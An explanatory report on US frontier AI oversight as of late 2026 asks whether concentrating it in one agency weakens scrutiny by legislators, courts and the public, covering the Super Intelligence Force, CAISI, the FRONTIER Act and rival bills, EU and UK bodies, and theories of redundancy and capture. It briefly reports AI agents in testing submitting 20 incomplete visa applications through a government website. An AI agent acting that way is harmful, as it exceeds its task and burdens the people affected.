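# Does putting frontier AI oversight in one agency weaken legislative and public scrutiny?

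## What does centralising frontier AI oversight mean, and who scrutinises the overseer?

On 4 October 2026 President Donald Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a new task force that coordinates the US government's work on artificial intelligence. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). If one official comes to hold most of what the government knows about the companies building advanced AI, will legislators, courts and the public learn more or less about those companies, and how will they find out what the official is doing?

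Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of developing them. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, do most of that work. Governments that oversee these companies do so by testing models, collecting incident reports, setting standards and bringing enforcement cases. Oversight is centralised when one body or official holds most of the information about these companies and most of the powers over them. Scrutiny here means the ability of legislators, courts and the public to find out what developers and their overseer do, and to demand reasons for it.

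The usual case for a strong central overseer starts from the power of AI companies. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, and Bill Baer, a former head of federal antitrust enforcement, make this case in Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026). They argue that a handful of firms decide how models behave and what data they use, with little transparency or review, and that only an expert federal agency can set rules of conduct for these firms. In their subtitle, they ask who is in charge of those in charge. They mean corporate executives, but the question applies equally to the agency they propose.

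### Four meanings of centralisation

People who disagree about centralisation often have different changes in mind. At least four go by the name:

1. Fewer bodies. The government merges agencies, or gives one of them tasks that several used to share.
2. One head. A single official runs the agency (a single-headed agency), in place of a commission, whose several members decide by vote.
3. A location closer to the president or the intelligence services. The overseer sits in the White House or in an intelligence agency, or answers to one, where it might have sat in a civilian department.
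4. Exclusive authority. A legal rule lets only one body act on a matter, so that other agencies or the states must stay out. Where federal law displaces state law in this way, lawyers speak of preemption.

Each change could affect scrutiny in a different way. A merger leaves fewer offices holding a copy of any given record. A single head has no colleague who can vote against a decision and publish a dissent. A move towards the intelligence services brings more of the work under secrecy rules. Exclusive authority prevents other bodies from investigating, such as a state attorney general who might have demanded the same documents.

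Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, shows that the four do not always occur together. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service, and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. They had 60 days to do it, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). The test sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". But *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) points out that the NSA director makes the final decision on whether a model crosses it. The order gives no body exclusive authority, since companies join voluntarily and it disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. The arrangement is dispersed if measured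 by the number of agencies, but outsiders can see very little of it.

Control can become more centralised even as the number of bodies rises. In the autumn of 2026 the Justice Department set up an AI task force. The law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a founding memorandum under which the department's units and federal prosecutors' offices should, when the task force asks, notify it before they open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. This gives prosecutors somewhat less freedom to act alone, though Bracewell thinks the practical effect remains to be seen.

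Oversight can also shift to another office without any change in the law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the administration has since renamed, is still the Commerce Department's AI testing body. But its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office as well, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The claim comes from two anonymous former officials, so it deserves some caution. If they are right, the center's formal place in the Commerce Department is a poor guide to who supervises it.

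### Three audiences and their tools

Legislators have the widest range of oversight tools. *Congressional Oversight and Investigations*, a brief for members of the US Congress, traces special investigations, reporting requirements and the use of the budget to the first Congresses. It describes modern tools ranging from formal hearings to a staff member's call to an official. Committees can compel testimony or documents by subpoena. The Senate confirms senior appointees. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies for Congress, and inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, report to both the agency's head and Congress. Many of these tools depend on particular statutes, and the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) includes an inventory of them.

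Senate confirmation, like other checks tied to an office, may miss duties added to the office later. AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that the Senate confirmed Clayton as intelligence chief in July 2026. Trump gave him the AI task force in October, so the July vote was not on his fitness to coordinate AI policy. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, welcomed the appointment but complained, "We still do not know what authority this new role will have" (MeriTalk, *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*). Legislators who do not know an official's powers will have trouble judging whether the official uses them well.

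Courts, by contrast, cannot open an inquiry on their own initiative. Someone harmed by a decision has to sue. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the law that governs how US agencies make rules and how courts review their decisions, the agency must then produce the record on which it acted and defend the reasons it gave at the time. But a lawsuit requires a decision to challenge, and a voluntary framework or an informal request to a company may not provide one.

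The public's formal tools are records requests and open meetings. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal agency records, subject to exemptions, and a separate law requires commissions to hold many of their meetings in public. In practice, people probably learn more from the press and from reports that agencies choose to publish. The federal road safety agency, for example, crash-tests cars and publishes the results. The Associated Press compares this with AI, where the testing center has stopped publishing its research.

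That change at CAISI shows how fragile voluntary publication is. According to Hickok, news emerged within days of the June order that the administration had asked the center to stop publishing its assessments of models. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. The order of events does not establish that the center's closer ties to the White House were the cause, since the reports stopped months before the Associated Press described the informal reporting line as recent. Either way, the request came from the administration and required neither a merger nor a new statute.

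The three audiences also depend on one another. A news story can prompt a committee to write to an agency, and the reply may give a plaintiff grounds to sue. When officials release little information, journalists do much of the early scrutiny. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* relied on other media's reports of the task force's charter because the White House had not released detailed information.

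### What governments and companies may keep secret

Three secrecy rules limit all of these tools. Under one of them, classification, only people the government has authorised may see information that officials judge would damage national security if released. Congressional committees can hear classified evidence behind closed doors, but their members cannot repeat it to voters.

Trade secrecy protects commercially valuable information, such as a method of training a model, that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. US law makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority.

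Executive privilege is the president's claim to withhold certain communications from Congress and the courts, mainly so that advisers can speak candidly. The claim has limits. In 1974 the Supreme Court ordered President Richard Nixon to surrender tape recordings for a criminal trial.

Different people control classification, trade secrecy and executive privilege. Officials can declassify a document, a company can publish its own secrets, and the president decides whether to waive executive privilege. The overseer's location therefore matters. An intelligence agency can readily classify information, while a body that advises the president personally can more plausibly invoke executive privilege. Trade secrecy applies to companies' data whichever body holds it, and most restricts the body that collects the most.

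Clayton's appointment has already drawn this objection. DiMolfetta (2026) observes in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that an intelligence chief now leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press (AP) that the choice of Clayton and a senior Pentagon official shows the administration framing model safety as a national security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy. He thinks this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Unnamed people cited by the AP counter that closeness to the president could bring the testing center prominence and money. The center is allocated only $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

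Some of the secrecy is justified, because a classified test keeps adversaries from working out which software attacks the government can detect. Even Hickok, who criticises the June order throughout, accepts this. She objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and assigns no role to the GAO, and she expects records requests to obtain neither the criteria nor the results. She contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, which have some combination of published criteria, public comment and reviewable records. Legally, her complaint is somewhat overstated, since Congress can still ask the GAO for an audit and FOIA still covers the agencies involved. But FOIA exempts properly classified records, so she is probably right that requests won't obtain the results.

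### Scrutiny of the companies and scrutiny of the overseer

A single reform can strengthen scrutiny of AI developers while weakening scrutiny of the government that oversees them, or the reverse. Scrutiny of developers covers how their models perform in tests, what went wrong and whether the companies fixed it. Scrutiny of the overseer covers what the government does with that information, including whether it ignored a warning or was lenient with a favoured company.

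Most of what US officials have proposed since October concerns developers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official on the task force, is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). Clayton wants companies to be "candid and comprehensive" when they talk to the government, according to an interview covered in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). Scott Kupor, another member, has suggested that independent auditors report to company boards while officials keep the ability to verify compliance (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*).

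In December six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. They also said they would aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If these plans work, the government and the boards will know considerably more than they do now, but as officials have described the plans so far, none includes a duty to give the information to Congress or publish it.

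There is a reasonable case for leaving that duty out, because a company that expects its incident report to reach the newspapers may delay it or write a shorter one. Confidentiality can therefore give the overseer better information while leaving everyone else with less.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that several agencies together obtain 40 of every 100 safety findings that the companies hold and publish half of them, so the public sees 20. If a single expert agency with better access obtains 80 but publishes only a fifth of them, the government learns twice as much but the public sees only 16. The public would see as many findings as before if the agency published a quarter of them, and more if it published a larger share. The effect of centralisation on public knowledge of the companies therefore depends on both how much the overseer obtains and how much it releases, though people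 arguing either side tend to mention only one.

Critics cited by the Associated Press worry that officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings in deference to the AI industry. More data from the companies would not reveal whether the overseer had done this. Outsiders would need the original findings, the correspondence about them, or a second body that had run its own tests and could contradict the official result.

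### The claim in testable form

The claim that centralisation weakens scrutiny can be checked only against a specific alternative. A single agency that publishes even a little may leave people better informed than a system in which companies police themselves under a voluntary accord. The same agency might look worse when compared with several agencies with overlapping powers, or with a commission that has the same powers and budget.

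Scrutiny also depends on who receives the information. A closed briefing may leave a Senate committee well informed without giving journalists any information, and whether a court could obtain the record is a separate question.

The kind of information also matters. It can be a test score, an incident report, the overseer's reasons for a decision or its private dealings with a company. A published score may mislead. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps without a human prompting each one), gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The booking may be correct even though the agent made a serious mistake along the way, and only someone who examines every step will notice. Releasing the log of those steps therefore discloses more than publishing the result.

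We can then compare centralised oversight with a stated alternative. Centralised oversight weakens scrutiny if a particular audience gets a particular kind of information about the developers or the overseer later than it would under the alternative, or doesn't get it at all. It also weakens scrutiny if that audience could demand reasons under the alternative but no longer can.

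## Who oversees frontier AI now, and which proposals would concentrate it?

No US agency has general power to approve or forbid a frontier AI model. As of December 2026, several federal offices and a few states share oversight, and Congress has not passed a law establishing the federal bodies that specialise in it.

### The agencies and states that share the work

CAISI tests models by agreement with the companies. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has not formally authorised it. A Commerce Secretary can therefore reshape it without a vote, as Howard Lutnick did in June 2025 when he rebranded the AI Safety Institute as CAISI.

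Executive Order 14409 also created a way for the government to access models with strong cyber capabilities. Under its voluntary framework, a developer can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order requires the Treasury, the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency and the White House cyber director's office to set up a clearinghouse, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can use it to coordinate how they find and patch software flaws.

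Federal influence over frontier models extends beyond the order's voluntary terms. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes two other interventions that month. The administration asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners, and export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, including Claude Fable 5, from public use. The Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider. Of the federal powers used this year, the department's export powers come closest to a veto over a model.

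Commerce also decides which foreign buyers may receive advanced AI chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 19 November the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records showing that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May. The public did not see those figures until a legislator released them six months later.

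The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law. It can demand documents from a developer that it suspects of misleading customers about safety, but it doesn't license models or test them before release.

California, New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier safety laws, although New York's does not take effect until January 2027. Under California's law, reports of serious incidents go to the state's emergency services office, so state officials can learn of them without asking a federal agency. More states may follow. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November and won attorney general offices in five more states, and Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress.

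### The Super Intelligence Force

Since October, the Super Intelligence Force has tried to coordinate the federal part of this oversight. In his announcement, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), Trump gave it the task of coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

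Clayton chairs it. The vice chairs, according to the reported charter, are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. David Sacks, the previous White House AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government.

The force has no statute of its own, so it cannot fine a company or order it to hand over a document. But its leaders run agencies with legal powers. Ferguson's FTC can open an investigation. As intelligence chief, Clayton coordinates the group of agencies that includes the NSA, whose director decides which models the June order covers. An understanding reached inside the force could therefore influence several agencies at once, even though each decision would still formally come from a separate office.

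Clayton has described one such use of influence. After Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing, he said of the government's response, "We immediately told Anthropic, you need to get in there" and help those affected, according to MeriTalk. An instruction like that works quickly, but unless someone records and releases it, outsiders can't check what officials asked for or whether the company complied.

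The force owes the president a report within 120 days, which, counted from the announcement, means by 1 February 2027. The charter, as Hindustan Times summarises press accounts of it, asks for a review of:

- risks in finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and water, as well as biosecurity
- civil liberties and standards for advanced models
- the possible harm from too much regulation
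- whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to report security incidents to the government.

Such a reporting duty would probably need new legislation. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) describes a task force that is concentrating for now on what current law allows.

Apart from Trump's announcement and a few interviews, most public information about the force still comes from press reports. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, but not to Congress. The White House may well publish the February report, since it will contain recommendations the administration wants to promote. It is less likely to publish the advice the force rejects.

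Two House Democrats, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, have objected to the arrangement. Trahan told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or just be a public relations exercise. Both have competing bills, so they are not neutral, but Trahan's point holds because a president can abolish a task force as easily as he created it, and without a statute Congress has set no duties against which to judge its work. Gottheimer's question will be easier to answer after February.

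### Where the House bills would put the power

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, have produced the most detailed legislative plan, which has changed twice since June. Their first version was a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would write CAISI into law within the Commerce Department, under a director appointed by the Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. CAISI would license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to audit developers. It would receive up to $100 million a year for three years, about ten times its present allocation.

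The draft would also displace, for three years, any state law aimed specifically at the development of AI models, including laws that have little to do with catastrophic risk. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office named as examples a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data and parts of another on marking AI-generated content.

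A single bill of that size could have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it up. The safety rules for the most powerful systems became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. It would give most of the daily work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the minimum requirements for companies' safety plans, license the auditors and receive the incident reports. The under secretary could also reduce the number of companies covered by raising the law's thresholds for computing power and spending, but only Congress could lower those thresholds.

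The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates this post in a single line of its definitions, which says the Secretary of Commerce appoints the under secretary. The department's other under secretaries need Senate confirmation. The Constitution lets Congress allow department heads to appoint "inferior officers", and an official who works under the Secretary's direction probably qualifies. The arrangement is therefore probably lawful, but senators would lose the hearing at which they could question a nominee and extract promises about disclosure. The June draft treated CAISI's director the same way, so the lack of Senate confirmation may have carried over when the sponsors changed the official's title.

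The greatest power in the bill belongs to the Secretary. If a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary may suspend or restrict its development, its release or its use inside the company. The risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight. The process has two stages:

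1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days.
2. The Secretary makes a written finding of fact and issues a final order, which lasts 90 days. Renewing it requires a new finding.

The Secretary must consult the under secretary before making a finding but does not need the under secretary's agreement. The under secretary, who is the technical specialist, could therefore object but could not stop or compel an order.

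Under the clause, no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk by any other means. An export control justified mainly by fear of an imminent catastrophe would be unenforceable, though officials might escape the clause by giving a different reason, such as keeping a model from a foreign government. The authority is strongly exclusive, but it covers a narrow set of actions. Other agencies could still investigate a developer, and the FTC could bring a deception case. The clause may even help scrutiny, because in such an emergency it would replace informal pressure with a procedure that ends in a written finding.

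The bill's limits on state law are narrower than those in the June draft, but they have no expiry date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. The sponsors very probably meant this to cover existing laws too, despite the word "new", because the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the clause's targets. States would keep their general consumer, privacy and criminal laws, and their rules protecting children. Their attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue under the federal law, but a suit by the US Attorney General over the same violations would put theirs on hold.

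Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November. The revision would put a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary in charge, a lower rank than under secretary but with a stronger check on the appointment. It would also displace only state laws with weaker protections than the federal rules and keep those with stronger ones, "to create a federal floor", as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) quotes it. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

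Both the July and November versions leave the new office in a department with large commercial responsibilities. House Democrats are already investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chip exports. The investigation alone does not show that they did, and the department says it followed proper procedure in a related smuggling case. Still, a future Secretary could decide whether to suspend a company's model while also ruling on exports by that company's main chip supplier.

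### Other bills and other homes

Several competing bills would give the central role to a different body. Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Commerce would write the rules with the Pentagon and the NSA, but the NSA would examine covered models before release, for 30 days with a possible 30-day extension. Companies would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill would make the NSA's role under the June order mandatory.

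The AI Kill Switch Act would give shutdown powers to the Department of Homeland Security. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, and the two bills could conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, another law could authorise restricting a model over imminent catastrophic risk only if it expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section. If Congress passed both bills without reconciling them, a developer facing a shutdown order from Homeland Security could argue that only the Commerce Secretary had the power to issue it.

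Senators have considered other bodies for this oversight. Mark Warner's framework includes a SAFE AI Act that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency, lead model testing and verification. Three House members, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, have released an outline under the same name. Warner has also worked with Brian Schatz and Andy Kim on a proposal for a safety board. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Bernie Sanders and, in the House, Greg Casar, would go furthest. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would bar the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public.

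Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to the June order by proposing mandatory third-party testing. This could spread technical knowledge beyond the government, but how far would depend on who licensed the testers and who saw their results.

Each bill names a lead body, so Congress could easily disperse oversight by passing more than one. It may also pass none. Any bill that has not become law when the present Congress ends in early January must start again. Democrats will then control the Senate by 56 to 44 and the House by at least 259 to 173, but Trump could still veto their bills. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that he has praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Democrats also disagree about whether to have a special House panel on AI, which some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against to protect their jurisdictions.

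### The European and British arrangements

The European Union has concentrated authority further than any US law now does. Under its AI Act, only the European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office. The office is part of the Commission's administration, and its director is a Commission official whom the European Parliament does not confirm. National authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act. They can ask the Commission to act against a model's developer but cannot enforce the rules for these models themselves.

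The UK AI Security Institute concentrates expertise in one body but has little authority. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which appoints its leadership. The institute tests models by agreement with companies and cannot order them to hand models over. Existing regulators keep their powers.

| Arrangement | Head | Appointment | Exclusive authority | State or national law |
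|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI today | Director | Commerce Department, no Senate vote | None | Leaves state law in place |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | CAISI director | Commerce Secretary | None in the sponsors' summary | Displaces laws aimed at model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Under secretary; the Commerce Secretary issues emergency orders | Commerce Secretary appoints the under secretary | Only the Secretary may restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk | Displaces state duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no expiry |
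| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Assistant secretary | Senate confirmation | Depends on bill text still to come in late November | Displaces only weaker laws |
| EU AI Office | Director | European Commission | Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models | National authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act |
| UK AI Security Institute | Director | Government department | None | Leaves existing regulators' powers in place |

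### Why supporters want one body

The most practical reason for a single body is probably that expertise is scarce. Few people can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous, and AI companies pay them far more than governments usually do. The June draft would therefore let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal civil service scale. Splitting a small group of specialists among five agencies might leave no agency able to test a model properly. Gottheimer adds that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. But Britain has pooled experts in its institute without giving it exclusive powers, so the scarcity of experts is a better argument for a well-funded testing centre than for a monopoly.

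Supporters also care about speed. An AI system attacking computers may do serious damage while agencies discuss which of them should respond. Under the FRONTIER Act, one Secretary could act on a preliminary determination. The Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would require Homeland Security to consult Commerce and intelligence officials before ordering a shutdown. But a single body can also cause delays if it has too few staff. Gottheimer's bill would address this by permitting deployment if the government fails to finish a review in time.

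A single agency appeals to companies because it would give them one point of contact. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the June draft, warned against "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". A developer that must report the same incident under several laws, with different definitions and deadlines, has less time to fix the problem. Lieu has asked the industry whether it would rather answer to the federal government or to 50 states, but he would reject a law that stopped states from going further. A shared reporting system could address much of the companies' concern by letting them file one report that goes to several authorities.

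The argument for concentrating oversight that bears most directly on scrutiny is that it makes responsibility clear. When several agencies each hold part of the evidence about a dangerous model, each can blame another for failing to act. If one official has both the information and the power to act, a congressional committee knows whom to summon, and the official cannot easily plead ignorance. Clayton appeals to something like this when he says Americans want to know that "the government is the cop on the beat".

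The current plans would only partly concentrate oversight. The Super Intelligence Force has a chair and three vice chairs, each with another job. The FRONTIER Act would send incident reports to the under secretary but leave the decision to suspend a model with the Secretary. After a disaster, a committee would need to question both officials to find out who knew about the danger and who chose not to act.

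## Do legislators learn more from one agency or from several?

Members of Congress rarely see a frontier model's test results firsthand. They depend on an agency, or someone outside it, to notice a danger and tell them about it. With more agencies, more people might notice a danger, but each of them may have less expertise or assume that somebody else is looking.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

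In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguish two ways for legislators to watch an agency. In police-patrol oversight, a committee examines a sample of the agency's work on its own initiative, looking for departures from what Congress wanted. It reads documents, commissions studies and holds hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups inspect an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy. Legislators step in when someone complains.

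McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress sensibly preferred alarms to patrols. Many scholars at the time had seen few patrols and concluded that Congress neglected oversight. On a patrol, members spend hours on decisions that nobody minds, and they earn little credit for finding a violation that hurt none of their supporters. With an alarm, the person complaining does much of the searching. McCubbins and Schwartz also thought alarms would often work better, because statutes tend to be vague and legislators can learn from complaints which violations matter to someone.

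This works only if someone outside the agency can see the problem. People who live near a factory can smell its smoke, but the people a dangerous model might harm can't see its test results and may not know it exists before release. Only a fairly small group could raise an alarm about frontier AI: employees, outside testers, rival companies, other agencies and state officials. Some of them have signed confidentiality agreements or hold security clearances that restrict what they can say.

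Centralisation can shrink this group further. If federal law displaces a state's incident-reporting rules, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would, the state's officials no longer receive their own reports. The state's attorney general could ask for the federal reports, but would first need a reason to.

Alarms can also mislead. Arthur Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, used a formal model to work out when a legislator should believe one. Roughly, the person raising it must share the legislator's interests, face a penalty for lying, or have accepted a real loss to speak. An AI company that complains about a competitor's safety testing has an obvious motive. An employee who risks a job and valuable shares is more credible. Several alarms from people with different interests are therefore stronger evidence than the same number from people who would all gain from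 the same false story.

A single agency makes routine monitoring easier, since committee staff have one set of files to read and one head to call as a witness. But those files contain only that agency's account of events. If its officials left out a failed test, the staff may have no other document to check the files against.

### Spare brakes

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) that duplication in government, which reformers have often treated as waste, can make it more reliable. He borrowed the argument from engineering. Suppose a car has two separate brake circuits, either of which can stop it, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, both fail together only one time in a hundred. A third circuit reduces that to one in a thousand. Engineers can therefore build a reliable system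 out of unreliable parts, and Landau thought the US constitution did something similar with its separate branches, two legislative chambers, and federal and state governments.

A second agency is less likely to catch what the first misses if both have the same weaknesses, and AI agencies easily could. If both rely on test results that the developer supplies, an omission in those results misleads both. If both hire from the same few laboratories, their specialists may overlook the same things. The number of agencies therefore overstates the protection unless each can gather its own evidence.

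### Capture

An agency may withhold information on purpose, unlike Landau's brakes, which fail by accident. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort studied this possibility in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999). In their mathematical model, a company has private information that affects how much profit the government should let it keep. A regulator can discover some of this information and may agree to hide it in return for a favour.

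A regulator who learns everything about a company knows how much the company would gain from its silence, and the two can share that gain. If the government instead splits the information between two regulators who don't cooperate, each has less to withhold for the company, and neither can be sure what the other will reveal. The government can then spend less to deter collusion.

For frontier AI, this might mean that one agency receives the results of cyber tests while another receives incident reports. A company that wanted to conceal a dangerous capability would probably have to keep both agencies quiet. But neither agency would see everything, so each may miss a danger that shows up only when the two sets of evidence are combined. Regular meetings could fix this, but they would also make it easier for the agencies to agree on a common position. The Super Intelligence Force, which brings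 together the heads of several agencies, could have both effects.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) also objects to a central AI regulator, for reasons of practicality and political economy (how officials and interest groups pursue their own advantage through policy). The most important political-economy risk for scrutiny is capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates or some other organised group. Anyone who wants a favourable rule from a central regulator has only one office to win over.

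Ball proposes that the government authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would gain protection from tort suits (claims for damages) over customers' misuse of their models.

Competing certifiers could help legislators, because one might contradict another, and a developer that suddenly changed certifier would raise questions. But they could make matters worse if developers sought out the most lenient one, and Ball's plan includes safeguards against this. The government would still authorise and oversee every certifier, so an agency determined to protect a favoured company could put pressure on all of them at once. The plan's protection from lawsuits would also reduce scrutiny, because people who sue can often obtain a company's internal documents, and some of those suits would be blocked.

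Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, weigh similar trade-offs for international bodies. They warn that centralisation may make lobbying cheaper by creating "a single locus of influence", and they cite undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. But they also note that having several forums favours powerful groups, which can afford to send people to all of them when small groups can't. A civil rights organisation with two technology staff may be able to follow one AI agency quite well but would struggle to follow five.

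One argument for centralisation is that fragmented bodies must each pay for scarce machine learning experts and may work against one another. For example, the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons as substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals. Hydrofluorocarbons are also potent greenhouse gases, so the treaty conflicted with efforts to limit climate change, and governments took decades to agree an amendment that dealt with the problem.

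Cihon and colleagues, however, note that a central institution handles many issues, so its collapse would do more damage. If it survives but does little, it can hinder the creation of something better. They decline to give a general verdict and say that the details of the design matter most. They suggest sunset clauses and periodic renegotiation to avoid locking in a bad structure.

Not all of this applies to a national agency. Much of the concern about slow negotiations and diluted commitments arises because countries can refuse to join an international body, whereas an American developer can't opt out of a federal statute. The points about capture, scarce expertise and the burden of following several forums apply to both settings.

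### Leaving the work to someone else

The most serious theoretical objection to duplicate agencies comes from Michael Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003). Officials, unlike brake circuits, may work less hard when they have a backup. In Ting's game-theoretic model, agencies prefer to avoid effort, and each benefits from the other's success. Each is tempted to leave the work to the other, so two agencies can be less reliable than one.

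In Ting's model, if even one agency broadly shares the goals of the politician in charge, a second agency adds little and free-riding may make things worse. Duplication helps more when the agencies' goals differ from the politician's. The model is about completing tasks, not giving warnings, though noticing a hazard is also a task. If it does apply to warnings, a Congress that trusts the overseer has less need for a second one. The Democrats who take control of Congress in January will face officials who answer to Trump, so they have more reason to want another source.

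Having several agencies also makes it easier to spread the blame after a disaster. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy that doesn't require merging them. Every consequential decision about a frontier system would have a named owner. A record made before anyone acts would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. Officials could classify the record's contents but not the fact that it exists.

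Rosenbacke and colleagues address this rule mainly to AI laboratories, but a government agency could follow it too. If each of five agencies kept such records, a congressional committee would know which five people to summon. The proposal is new, and they acknowledge that naming someone achieves little if that person can't face consequences. Still, it weakens the argument that only a single agency can make responsibility clear.

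### How the effects combine

Invented numbers can make these effects easier to compare. Suppose a model has a hazard that legislators would want to know about. A single well-staffed agency has a 70% chance of noticing it. If it does, it has only a 60% chance of telling Congress, because its officials may be under pressure or may think the problem minor. Congress therefore has a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) of hearing about the hazard.

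Now suppose the government divides the same staff between two agencies. Each is weaker and notices the hazard only 50% of the time, but still reports 60% of what it notices, so each warns Congress 30% of the time. Both stay silent 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so Congress hears from at least one 51% of the time.

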